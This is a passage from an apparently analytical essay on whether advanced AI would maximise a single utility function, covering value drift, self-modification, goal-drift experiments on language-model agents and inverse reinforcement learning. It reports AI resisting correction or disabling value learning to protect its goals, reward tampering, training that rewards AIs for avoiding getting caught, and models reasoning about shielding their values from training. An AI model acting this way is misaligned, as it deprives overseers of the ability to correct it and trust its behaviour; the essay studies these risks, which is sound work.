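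But nobody knows how strong this pressure is. Humans have been around for hundreds of thousands of years and still make inconsistent choices in puzzles like Allais's. This shows that intelligent beings can stay incoherent for a long time, but it is weak evidence about AI, since editing software may be far easier than changing a brain. The pressure also doesn't clearly apply to a system that has nothing like preferences and only tends to behave in certain ways.

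Grace isn't sure that an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It is then implicitly indifferent between $1 and $2, and repeating the step makes it indifferent between any two sums of money. If a trader takes its money, the agent has lost nothing it values. The assistant program avoids this problem because its preference for keeping money is firm enough that it recognises the bad deal as a loss. An agent therefore has to hold some preferences fixed while it repairs the others.

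### Simplifying values without any losses

Reflection could also unify a mind's values even if they cause no waste. In what Richard Ngo calls *value systematisation*, an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Someone who objects to theft, lying and broken promises might decide that all three are wrong because they hurt people, and then stop objecting to lies that hurt nobody. Scientists do something similar when they replace several laws with a more general one and correct the old laws where they conflict with it.

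Ngo's account explains how drives that each cover a small part of life could become a goal that covers everything, a question he thinks shard theorists have neglected. On his account, an AI could also develop a large-scale goal without anybody exploiting its inconsistencies. But a simpler set of values doesn't have to be a utility function over outcomes. Some philosophers who tried to systematise morality became utilitarians, while others followed Kant and looked for a principle about how a person should act. Many thoughtful people still hold several values that they can't reduce to one. An AI might care more about simplicity than they do, especially if training rewards compact explanations, but this is a guess.

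### When one utility function can overwrite another

Byrnes's commenter offered a different argument against mixed minds. Suppose an agent uses one utility function, u1, in some situations and another, u2, in the rest. The commenter argued that this arrangement is unstable because whenever the agent uses u1, it has an incentive to rewrite its own code so that it always uses u1.

Suppose that an agent acts on u1 today and will act on u2 tomorrow. By the standard of u1, tomorrow is worth 10 if the agent still acts on u1 and 4 if it acts on u2, and rewriting the switch between them loses 1. The agent rewrites the switch because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 4. It would do so for any loss below 6. With a loss of 1, it would do so if the chance of acting on u2 tomorrow were more than one in six.

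The example assumes that u1 counts what happens tomorrow. If u1 scores only how well the agent answers the current question, tomorrow is worth 0 whether or not the agent rewrites the switch, and rewriting it loses 1. The agent also has no reason to rewrite the switch if u1 scores the agent's behaviour under u2 as highly as its behaviour under u1, because tomorrow is then worth 10 whichever function governs. Similarly, a doctor who is strict at the hospital and easygoing at home may be glad, even while at work, to be easygoing at home.

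The example also assumes that the agent can modify itself. If it can't, it may still try to avoid the situations in which u2 takes over. Shard theorists expect something like this from the more agent-like drives. A drive to be healthy might steer a person away from the sweet shop, so the drive for sweets never becomes active. Because the person no longer gets rewards for eating sweets, the drive for them gradually loses influence. In our example, avoiding u2's situations is worthwhile if the agent loses less than 6 by doing so. If it loses 7, it gets only 3 and does better to put up with u2.

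Finally, the example assumes that the agent can't resist or bargain when it acts on u2. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to belong to either function, so that leaving the switch alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 by the standard of u1. If the agent, while acting on u2, has protected u2 so well that an attempt to overwrite it succeeds only half the time, and a failed attempt puts u2 in charge, the attempt is worth only 7 − 1 = 6, so it is better to leave the switch alone. There might also be a compromise policy worth 8 by both standards. Adopting it would be an improvement by both, and the agent would then have one scale. But if every available compromise is worth less than 7 by one of the standards, it is better for the two functions to keep taking turns.

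The commenter's argument is therefore strongest for an AI with conflicting long-term aims and easy access to its own code, and weak for an AI whose drives are mostly about the task at hand. Byrnes replied that we don't need to describe an agent that switches between u1 and u2 as having two utility functions, because we can always combine them into one. That is true as a description, but the combined function would score u2's days by u2's standard. An agent that actually used it would have no reason to interfere with the switch, whereas an agent that judged every day by u1's standard would.

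### Pure and impure consequentialism

An agent can have a single utility function and still care about how it gets its results. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes describes a *pure* consequentialist, which cares only about the state of the world after it acts, especially long after. An *impure* consequentialist also cares about other things, such as what happens along the way.

An AI that wanted a particular person to end up with power might lock that person up somewhere safe, gather as much power as it could, and hand it over at the end. An AI that wanted the person to keep power throughout would have to behave very differently. Gillen would call both AIs consequentialist, since the outcomes they want explain what they do. Gillen and Byrnes both expect advanced AI to be what Byrnes calls impure, so they disagree mainly about the word "consequentialist".

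Byrnes strongly expects superintelligent AI to have some consequentialist preferences, because the best way to accomplish something ambitious is to want it done. Byrnes also considers three arguments that all its preferences would be consequentialist.

The first argument is that pure consequentialists would outcompete impure ones. Byrnes expects a single AI to become powerful enough to prevent rivals from ever appearing, and doubts that it would have to be pure to do so. The mathematician John von Neumann wasn't a pure consequentialist, but an AI equivalent to a million fast, telepathic copies of him could probably block rivals. This answer depends on one AI winning early. If many AIs competed for a long time, those that gave up resources to keep their rules might lose ground, unless customers or the law rewarded them for doing so.

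Another argument is that an AI's consequentialist preferences would override its other preferences within its own mind. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong, or at least overstated, because an AI optimises what it wants to optimise, by methods it is willing to use. Talk of "optimization pressure" sometimes wrongly suggests an outside force that wears down the AI's rules. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend doesn't treat this as an annoying rule and look for ways round it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has also argued that AI systems could have motives of this kind. For example, an AI might refuse to lie without wanting to minimise the number of lies in the world, so it would have no reason to tell one lie to prevent five.

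The remaining argument, like Ruthenis's, is that training will favour systems that explicitly pursue reward and care about nothing else. Byrnes finds this argument "real and scary" for brain-like AI, but only because developers usually reward an AI for what it visibly does. An AI that avoids getting caught doing bad things can then earn the same reward as one that avoids doing them. Byrnes thinks the human brain develops compassion through rewards that don't depend only on outward behaviour, and is trying to work out how an AI's reward function could do the same. Until somebody succeeds, the training argument is the most serious of the three for the kind of AI that Byrnes expects.

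These arguments for purity are about what an AI's utility function will contain, not directly about whether the AI will think by maximising utility. An impure consequentialist could predict the whole history that each option would produce, including its own conduct, score those histories, and choose the option with the best one. Its rules would lower the scores of histories in which it broke them.

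### Writing the mixture down

Byrnes's commenter agreed that mixed preferences are possible but thought that anyone who proposes them should write down the utility function over histories that those preferences imply. Otherwise, the proposer can easily imagine one trade-off in one case and a different one in another, and believe that the proposal works in both. Once written down, the function may turn out to be so complicated that an AI is unlikely to learn it.

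For example, suppose an AI wants to save lives and also wants to be honest. We might write

U = lives saved − k × lies told by the AI.

We have to choose k, the number of lives that would justify one lie. We also have to say whether a true but misleading statement counts as a lie, and whether the AI is responsible for lies told by a program it wrote. Each answer makes the function longer. If we leave a question open, training will settle it in a way we didn't choose.

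It is fair to demand this of someone proposing a design, and Byrnes admitted that he hadn't written such a function down. The demand is weaker as an argument that AI won't learn mixed preferences. People learn to care about both honesty and results, though nobody has ever written down the function for how they trade these off. How complicated a function is also depends on the concepts available. "My operators stayed in control" would take an enormous formula to express in terms of atoms, but it may be short for an AI whose world model already has concepts of operators and control. According to shard theory, learned values are mostly about concepts in the world model. The difficulty is then making sure the AI's concept of control matches ours, including in situations that never came up in training.

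### Do rules survive in an AI's successors?

Gillen thinks that preferences about one's own acts are weak in a particular way, because they don't in themselves give an AI a reason to build successors that share them. An AI that wants more people to be alive will build a successor that wants this too, because such a successor will save more lives. But an AI that is only averse to committing murder itself needs some extra mechanism to pass that aversion on. Gillen compares this with disgust at picking up insects. Someone who feels it may be happy for another person to pick them up, and might even choose to lose the feeling if it got in the way of something important.

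In the formula above, suppose that k is 100 and that the AI can build either an honest successor that would save 1,000 lives or one that would save 1,010 but tell 50 lies. If only the AI's own lies count, it builds the dishonest successor. If its successor's lies count as well, the dishonest one scores 1,010 − 100 × 50 = −3,990, and the AI builds the honest one. The rule against lying can therefore be lost or kept when the AI builds a successor, depending on whether the rule covers what the AI's creations do.

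Byrnes suggested two kinds of preference that might survive. An AI could want the world to keep a certain property at all times, such as that people remain in control. This preference doesn't refer to the AI itself, so a successor can share it, and Gillen agreed that such goals are stable. Or the AI could have a sense of responsibility like ours, by which you are a bad friend if you build a robot to murder your friend, even though you didn't do the killing yourself. Byrnes wasn't sure whether this idea would hold up under enough philosophical scrutiny.

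Another participant, apparently the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, thought disgust was the wrong comparison, because most people don't endorse their disgust on reflection. The rules we would want an AI to have are more like honesty, loyalty and integrity. If someone who really valued integrity had to build a successor, and their employer told them to give it integrity too, they would either try or openly refuse. Greenblatt also doubted that a person of high integrity looks for loopholes.

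Gillen answered that any agent with several goals will search for unusual ways to achieve all of them at once without breaking its rules. The agent would see these as clever solutions, though the person who wrote the rules might call them loopholes. Gillen accepted that the AI Greenblatt described would pass on its rules, but said this was because it already wanted to defer to the people giving it instructions. Nobody knows how to build that desire so that it lasts as an AI becomes more intelligent and finds more options. Gillen also said their own integrity is mostly a matter of thinking about whether other people will end up better off, with some soft rules that quickly exclude bad plans.

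Greenblatt found it bizarre that someone could endorse a rule on reflection and yet not pass it on, since your future self is a kind of successor. This argument works only if the rule covers your future self too. An AI that wants never to lie has to decide whether "I" includes the version of itself that will exist after its next edit. If it does, the AI has a reason to preserve its honesty whenever it changes its own code, and perhaps also to build honesty into other systems. Otherwise, it could remove the rule without breaking it.

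## Can a mind maximise utility while its values are changing?

Byrnes's commenter saw no conflict between changing values and thinking by maximising utility, but whether they conflict depends on what changes. An AI may act differently because it has learnt a new fact, because its whole picture of the world has changed and its old goals no longer make sense, or because it now wants something else.

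### Learning, crisis and drift

Suppose a household robot's utility is 1 if its owner gets the drink she prefers and 0 if she doesn't. It thinks there is a 60% chance that she prefers tea and a 40% chance that she prefers coffee. Bringing tea has an expected utility of 0.6. Asking her first guarantees the right drink but annoys her slightly, which lowers utility by 0.1, so asking has an expected utility of 0.9. The robot asks, finds out that she prefers coffee, and brings coffee from then on. It used one utility function throughout, though an observer might think its preferences had changed.

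Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that AI could learn what to value in roughly this way. The agent starts with many candidate utility functions and scores an outcome by

Σ P(U | evidence) × U(outcome),

which is the average of the candidates' scores, weighted by how probable each candidate is. The weights change as evidence comes in, but the rule for combining them stays the same.

A bigger discovery can leave an agent without a usable utility function. An agent's ontology is the set of things that its model of the world contains, and its utility function may refer to those things. If the agent replaces the model, the function may no longer have a clear meaning, which de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an ontological crisis. For example, a forestry robot might score a point for every living tree and then learn that a grove of aspens can be a single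 organism, with thousands of trunks growing from shared roots. If the robot fells one trunk, it loses a point if each trunk counts as a tree, but not if the whole organism counts as one tree and the roots survive. The old function doesn't specify which reading to use, and de Blanc points out that the agent has to resolve this before it can plan. It can then go back to maximising.

Value drift is a change in what an agent wants that doesn't come from learning new facts or adopting a new model of the world. Suppose an agent has an apple and will eat whatever fruit it has the day after tomorrow. Today it values an orange at 1 and an apple at 0.8, so it gives up 0.1 of utility to swap and comes out 0.1 ahead. Overnight its preference reverses. It now values an apple at 1 and an orange at 0.8, so it gives up another 0.1 to swap back. Each choice maximised its utility at the time, but the agent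 ends up with the apple it started with and has lost 0.2. By either day's values, it would have done better not to swap at all.

On each day, the agent thinks just as a utility maximiser does, but it doesn't use the same scale on both days.

The waste occurs because the agent's preferences on both days are about the same meal. An agent that wants to eat an orange today and an apple tomorrow wastes nothing by paying for both. Small changes in preference can also be harmless. Our agent swaps only if it prefers the other fruit by more than the price of 0.1, so it would never trade if the difference in value varied only between −0.05 and 0.05.

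The agent could also avoid the waste by predicting the reversal. By today's standard, swapping twice is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so keeping the apple, worth 0.8, would be better. But an irreversible swap would be worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Today's agent would therefore give up as much as another 0.1 to stop tomorrow's agent from swapping back.

### Why developers can't just write the values down

Millidge argues that developers can't write down an AI's utility function once and lock it, at least for complicated goals in the real world. If they could, value drift would be easy to prevent. A planner needs an evaluator that can score any future it considers, and Millidge thinks people who write about utility maximisers too often assume that one is available.

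The designers of an AI meant to fill the universe with paperclips could write a function that scores what the AI observes, but they would have to know what a universe full of paperclips looks like through the AI's sensors. The AI would also get no credit for paperclips it couldn't see. It would do best to stare at the ones it had, because it would lose points whenever it turned away to make more. If it later fitted itself with a new camera, the function might stop working.

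The designers could instead score the AI's internal estimate of the state of the world, which can include paperclips that it isn't looking at. But the AI develops this estimate as it learns, in a form that its designers can't know in advance. It may also reorganise the estimate later. The utility function would then be applied to numbers whose meanings had changed, and the AI would be in an ontological crisis.

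Chess and Go programs avoid most of this because the rules fix what a position is and what counts as winning. They still need an evaluator to estimate how good an unfinished position is. The designers of the chess computer Deep Blue wrote one by hand, while AlphaGo learnt its own. For messier goals, Millidge expects an AI to learn its evaluator from examples of situations and their scores.

A planner tends to choose plans that its learnt evaluator overrates. Suppose 1,000 familiar plans are each worth 5, and the evaluator's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 8.2. Now add 1,000 strange plans, unlike any in the evaluator's training data. Each is worth 0, but the errors on them have a standard deviation of 4, so the highest score among them is about 13, and the planner chooses a worthless plan. If it considered only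 ten plans of each type, the overestimates would be smaller, with highest scores of about 6.5 for the familiar plans and 6.2 for the strange ones. Millidge warns that planners often exploit errors like these because it can be easier than doing the task.

Developers have some remedies, such as penalising plans that depart too far from ordinary behaviour. One LessWrong commenter suggested scoring each plan by a value that it almost certainly exceeds, and requiring more certainty when there are more plans to choose from. In our example, subtracting 3.2 standard deviations from each score brings the best familiar plan down to 5 and the best strange one to about 0, so the planner correctly chooses the familiar plan. But this depends on a good estimate of how large the errors are, and such estimates are least reliable in strange situations.

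If the AI keeps learning after its release, its values can also drift. As its world model grows, its evaluator has to grow too, or the AI won't be able to judge the new situations it can imagine. Each update may also change the scores of old situations. Millidge worries that an AI could end up with bad values through an unlucky set of experiences or the gradual effect of random noise in the learning process. For example, an agent that fails at almost everything early on may learn that every action is bad, and then ignore the good ones.

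Millidge also sees advantages in this. Developers could correct an AI's values after release by giving it better examples. The evaluator would probably be the same type of network as the rest of the AI, so it should handle new situations about as well as the AI's other abilities do. If a planner optimised too hard against its evaluator, Millidge expects it would chase noise and act incoherently rather than efficiently pursue an alien goal.

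A reader of Millidge's post objected to this last point, arguing that the best choices according to any utility function are coherent, even if the function is broken. If an evaluator broke and began scoring the AI's sensor readings directly, the AI could pursue certain readings very competently. The reader accepted that some evaluators might break so unevenly that the AI would act incoherently.

Which of these happens probably depends on whether the errors last. If the evaluator keeps overrating the same strange plan, the AI will keep choosing it and will look like an agent with a strange goal. If each failure changes the evaluator, the planner will find a different error next time, and the AI's actions may serve no consistent goal. In both cases, the AI still predicts results and chooses by their scores, so Millidge's argument counts only against wrapper minds.

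### Why assume that goals are fixed?

The blogger nostalgebraist asks why alignment theorists so often assume that an advanced AI will have a final goal that never changes. People can plan in almost any area and for almost any purpose, but nobody does all their planning for one permanent goal. Humans became far more capable than other apes without such a goal, so great ability can't require one. nostalgebraist accepts that a mind with a fixed goal would protect it, but points out that this doesn't explain how a mind would acquire one.

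In a later essay, nostalgebraist argued that values have to be as open to revision as beliefs, because we value things in the world and our understanding of those things changes. A child who loves spaceships at eight may love astronautical engineering at eighteen and research on spin glasses (a type of disordered magnet) at thirty. A wrapper mind would gain all the thirty-year-old's abilities but keep using them to pursue the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship.

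One reader replied that, on the standard view, human values are a very complicated fixed goal that we haven't finished working out. The child might always have loved finding out how things work, and have been learning what satisfied that love. But any behaviour fits some utility function, so it is hard to tell such learning from a change of values that we later describe as learning.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered nostalgebraist's question differently. He said Yudkowsky usually assumes that an AI's goals start out unstable. Training, or the AI's changes to itself, then makes them more stable, because an agent that keeps steering in one direction has more influence over the future than one that keeps changing direction. This process can begin without a stable goal, because at each moment the agent would prefer its current goal to last, even though its earlier and later selves would prefer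 different ones.

Bensinger imagines a woman called Alice who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. As a human, she might try to cure herself or chain up the werewolf. Or she and the werewolf could agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal, which would save them the effort of undoing each other's work.

Alice is in the same position as the agent that switches between two utility functions, where each side gets a turn and can retaliate. Value drift, however, often goes only one way, so the earlier agent can restrict what the later one does without being punished for it. This puts the earlier agent in a stronger position, but only if it knows a change is coming and has some way to prevent it. If the drift is too gradual to notice, the agent loses this advantage and could end up with very different values, even if it sincerely wanted to keep the ones it had at every stage.

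A learning agent may also have a reason to adopt new values. Another commenter imagined someone whose ordinary moral values, such as not stealing and being nice, give little guidance on which charity to choose. The person might adopt utilitarianism to fill the gap, then limit it wherever it conflicts with the older values. This seems a realistic account of how thoughtful people change. But it applies only to agents whose values leave gaps, and an agent with a utility function that already ranks every outcome has no gaps to fill.

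A mind whose goals keep changing could still be dangerous. As another reader pointed out, it will still usually want things that help with almost any goal, such as money and influence.

### When an agent protects its values

Omohundro (2008) also argued that capable AI will try to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the AI still pursue it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalised this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that it holds only for some agents.

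In their model, an agent's utility function gives every step a score u between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores and gives later ones less weight:

V = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a perfect score at every step adds up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. At each step, the agent can also replace its utility function with any other.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. The interface has a bug, and a certain command would replace the agent's utility function with one that always gives 1. To put numbers on this, suppose that the agent expects to average 0.6 per step if it plays properly, for a total of 6. If it uses the command, it will stop trying to win, and will average only 0.1 by its original function, for a total of 1. What it does depends on how it evaluates the future:

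- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the function it will have by then. Using the command is worth 10, so it does.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its current function, but doesn't take into account that the command would change how it plays. Both options look worth 6, so it is indifferent and might use the command by accident.
- A *realistic* agent scores the future with its current function and predicts how it would play afterwards. Using the command is worth 1, so it refuses.

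People who refuse heroin because they expect it would leave them wanting little else reason like the realistic agent. A hedonistic agent would count satisfying those future cravings as a reason to take the drug.

Everitt and colleagues prove that an optimal realistic agent changes itself only in ways that are harmless according to its original utility function, such as making its code run faster. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already reached a similar conclusion for agents that modify themselves only when they strictly gain by it. The proof leaves a gap that matters in practice, because if the chess agent's utility is just the reward it receives, it might still tamper with the program that reports who won. This would raise its reward without changing its utility function.

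Omohundro's argument therefore applies only to an agent that can foresee how a change would affect its behaviour, judges the result by its present values, and cares enough about the distant future. If γ is 0.9 and the agent's values will not start to drift for 50 steps, everything after that point is worth at most 0.9⁵⁰ × 10 ≈ 0.05 to it now, so it won't give up more than that to prevent the drift.

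The theorem covers only changes that the agent chooses. Drift in a learnt evaluator is a side effect of ordinary experience, so even a realistic agent would have to notice the drift before it could respond. Once it noticed, it would have many opportunities to interfere. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, argues that if an AI updates its values while it works, its current values will influence what it does and therefore how those values change. For example, it might avoid people who were likely to change its mind.

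An AI whose developers gave it the wrong utility function would resist correction, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. If they had designed it to learn values by replacing one function with another, it would have reason to turn the learning off. The robot that brings drinks has no such reason, because learning what its owner likes raises its expected utility from 0.6 to 0.9 under the function it already has. An AI may therefore accept a correction if it treats it as information about its existing goal, but resist the same correction if it treats it as a new goal.

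The theorem shows that a realistic utility maximiser has a reason to stay as it is. It can't show that a bundle of drives will turn into a utility maximiser, because it assumes that the agent already is one.

### How far do AI agents drift?

Most experiments on drift in AI agents test whether a language model keeps to a goal it was given in writing. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model had standing instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, it then received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal but never ordered it to switch.

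The researchers measured what share of its budget the model spent on stocks that served its assigned goal, with and without this pressure. The drift score was the difference, so a fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to seek profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Telling the models to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other reduced the scores considerably.

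In another test, the models had to seek profits temporarily and then go back to cutting emissions. Most drifted further from their original goal the longer they had sought profits. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its original goal even after 64. The models failed to sell the old stocks more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

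To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. Then they filled the record with examples of the model replying in gibberish, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to do badly again. This suggests the models were copying the pattern of their earlier replies, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

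If that explanation is right, the experiment measured habit more than value drift, and the models were like the heavily trained mice that kept pressing a lever for a drink they no longer wanted. But the models that drifted most were also the most likely to name the wrong goal when the researchers asked what they were pursuing. Those answers could be more copying, or the models' representation of the goal could have changed too.

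Newer models do much better on the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift in 2025 models from four developers over 30 quarters of pressure, though these models were given stronger instructions. But when these models took over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. In one version, most of the other models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited.

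Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the models' instructions from profits to emissions after 15 quarters. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profits, while a version of Claude that reasoned before answering usually switched to the new goal. A model that never drifts may therefore be pursuing its goal or just repeating its earlier choices. Changing the goal partway through helps to tell these apart, much as making food worthless to rats helps to show whether they are acting out of habit.

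Some apparent drift may reveal values that were there from the start. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents readily broke instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but were much less likely to break instructions to protect them. The agents tended to break instructions more often as they met more arguments for doing so. As they drifted from their instructions, they may have been moving towards preferences that training had already given them. The experiments covered only three models and three pairs of values, all related to safety.

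*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), a review of test methods, reports that there is no standard criterion for goal drift. An agent that changes its priorities because of new intelligence is adapting, while one that pursues a misreading of its orders has drifted. Someone who sees only the change in behaviour may be unable to tell which has happened.

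### How training changes expressed values

Training can change a model more permanently than a long conversation can. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions of small Llama and Qwen models during post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. At intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

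Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. When the researchers trained one Llama model on real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first 9% of training. When they trained the same model on synthetic answers instead, its neutrality barely changed, but its probability of giving a supportive answer rose by 0.15. People had built these data sets mostly to teach models to follow instructions, and did not intend to teach any view on immigration.

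Developers then usually train the model to favour some answers over others, a step called preference optimisation. With standard data sets, this had less effect, though in one case support on climate change rose by 0.27. The preferred and rejected answers in these data sets mostly expressed similar opinions, so they provided little signal for changing the model's opinions. Bhatia and colleagues then created pairs of answers that took opposite sides. When the supportive answers were preferred, one training method raised support on immigration by 0.53. Another method, which penalises a model for moving far from its earlier version, left support unchanged.

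A model's values can therefore change a lot early in post-training and much less later, depending on the data and the method. But these results measure opinions, and a model could change its opinion about immigration without changing its aims when managing a fund or writing a program. The developers also imposed the changes, so the results don't show whether a model would protect its values if it could.

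To protect its values from training, a model would have to foresee what training will do to them. In October 2026, Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3 had reasoned about this, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 described an example the following month. Such reasoning is some evidence that models have the foresight a realistic agent needs. It is much weaker evidence that they have a single utility function, because one strong drive active during training could produce the same reasoning.

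## If the values cannot be read off, how could anyone tell they are there?

If an AI's values may be both hidden and changing, someone who claims it maximises utility can explain away almost any result. Suppose the AI pays $1,000 to save a day in one project but refuses to pay $50 to save a day in another. The defender can say that its utility function responds to some difference between the projects. If the AI reverses a decision a month later, the defender can say its values have drifted. If nobody finds a scoring rule in its weights, the defender can say the rule is well hidden. Any of these answers might be true, but a claim that fits every possible result doesn't help anyone predict what an AI will do.

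To make the thesis testable, its defenders have to say in advance what the utility function may depend on and how the AI turns it into choices. They can then estimate the function from some of the AI's choices and use it to predict others. Most of what we know about this method's limits comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. In that field, "reward" means whatever the agent is trying to maximise, so it corresponds to utility and isn't necessarily a training signal.

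### Many rewards fit one behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that many reward functions can make the same observed behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, the reward is always zero, so every action is equally good and any behaviour is optimal. They suggest choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour scores higher than the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the zero function, but it is a rule of thumb and can pick the wrong function.

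Even reward functions that seem to describe opposite preferences can fit the same behaviour equally well. Suppose a robot walks from room A through room B to room C, where its task ends, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. One reward function gives it 10 for entering C and nothing for anything else. Another gives it 9 for entering B, subtracts 1 for every step it waits there, subtracts 10 for going back to A, and gives nothing for entering C. Walking straight to C is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the first function and 9 + 0 = 9 under the second. Waiting one step in B reduces the total to 8.1 under both. The two functions also give the same total for every other route from A, so we can't tell from watching the robot whether it wants to be in C or likes arriving in B.

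*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly how much about an agent's rewards stays ambiguous under various assumptions. If the agent makes random mistakes according to a known formula, with mistakes that lose more reward being less common, even unlimited observation can't rule out shifts of reward along a route like the one above. It also can't show how an action's average reward is divided among its possible results.

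For example, a robot has a button that turns on a red or a green light with equal probability. It might value red at 10 and green at 0, or red at −80 and green at 90. Pressing the button is worth 5 in either case, so the robot presses it if the alternative is worth 4. If someone then adjusts the button so that red comes up nine times in ten, pressing is worth 9 to the first robot and −63 to the second, but we could not have told from past behaviour which robot we had. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function inferred in one environment can be almost completely unconstrained in another that works differently. This seriously limits the use of inferred rewards for predicting what an AI will do in new situations.

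Better evidence can reduce the ambiguity. If someone always picks the better of two short stretches of behaviour, we may learn only how they rank the two. But if they sometimes pick the worse one, and do so less often when the gap is larger, their error rate shows how large the gap is. Under one standard formula, they pick the better option 73% of the time when it is better by 1, and 88% of the time when it is better by 2. With enough such comparisons, we could recover the reward for everything that can happen in the environment.

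An experimenter can also change the environment, as with the button. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that if we can freely choose what each action leads to, we need only a small number of experiments to learn as much about the reward as behaviour can reveal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that if an agent puts some value on acting randomly, observing it in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different rates of discounting the future, can be enough to recover its reward function up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simple test of whether a given set of observations is enough.

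These methods require the experimenter to know how the agent turns its reward into actions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard models of this step are wrong in most applications. The problem is worse for the thesis, because the dispute is about how an advanced AI gets from values to actions.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that we know how the agent makes decisions. They describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, where a planner is any rule for turning a reward function into behaviour, however foolish the rule. The behaviour is then

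π = p(R).

An observer sees π and has to work out both p and R. Suppose a kitchen robot can wash the dishes or leave them, and always washes them. At least three kinds of system would do this:

| System | Reward for washing | Reward for leaving | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward |
| Perfectly perverse planner | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward |
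| Fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Washes whatever the rewards are |

The first robot wants clean dishes, the second wants dirty ones but always acts against that goal, and the third wants nothing. More observations won't show which robot is which, even in new environments. The second robot reverses the sign of every reward and then chooses the worst option, so it always makes the same choice as the first. The third acts from habit, and a habit can cover any list of situations. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line because the planner can ignore the reward. If an assistant tried to serve the robot's wishes, then whatever it did, some reward function consistent with the evidence would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

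The obvious response, preferring the simplest explanation, can hardly help us choose between a perfect planner with reward R and a perverse one with reward −R. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and turning the first pair into the second adds only a couple of minus signs.

The fixed habit is always among the simplest explanations of the behaviour. Running a planner on its reward function produces the behaviour, so the shortest program for the two together can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The fixed habit needs only the program for the behaviour and a few more lines setting all rewards to zero.

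The explanation we would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to say which choices were mistakes. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would say how much of the price they offered for chocolate was due to the digits and how much to liking chocolate. People don't even agree on what is rational in Allais's puzzle, so behaviour alone is unlikely to settle such questions. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. Their other results depend on measuring length in a reasonable programming language, because an artificial language could make any chosen explanation short.

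They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, which can't come from the observations. People presumably share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

The problem matters less for the thesis than for attempts to read an AI's values. A machine that picks the highest score and one that reverses all the scores and picks the lowest do the same calculation in different notation, much like Elliott's agent with beliefs from 1 to 10. Both choose by comparing scored options. The fixed habit is a real alternative because it involves no comparison. But the shortest program for a complicated "habit" might contain a search through scored plans, and then "habit" would be a misleading name. Whether it does depends on the machinery. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only behaviour, but engineers can also inspect an AI's internals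 and change them.

### Scoring how goal-directed a system looks

Some researchers try to measure whether a system has goals at all before asking what they are. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of how a triangle moves around a small maze with four coloured balloons. If it is a "device", it chooses each move by reacting to its last move and whatever is in front of it. If it is an "agent", it heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some mistakes. Starting from even odds, they calculate how probable each explanation makes the observed path. Their figures imply these odds:

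| Path | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
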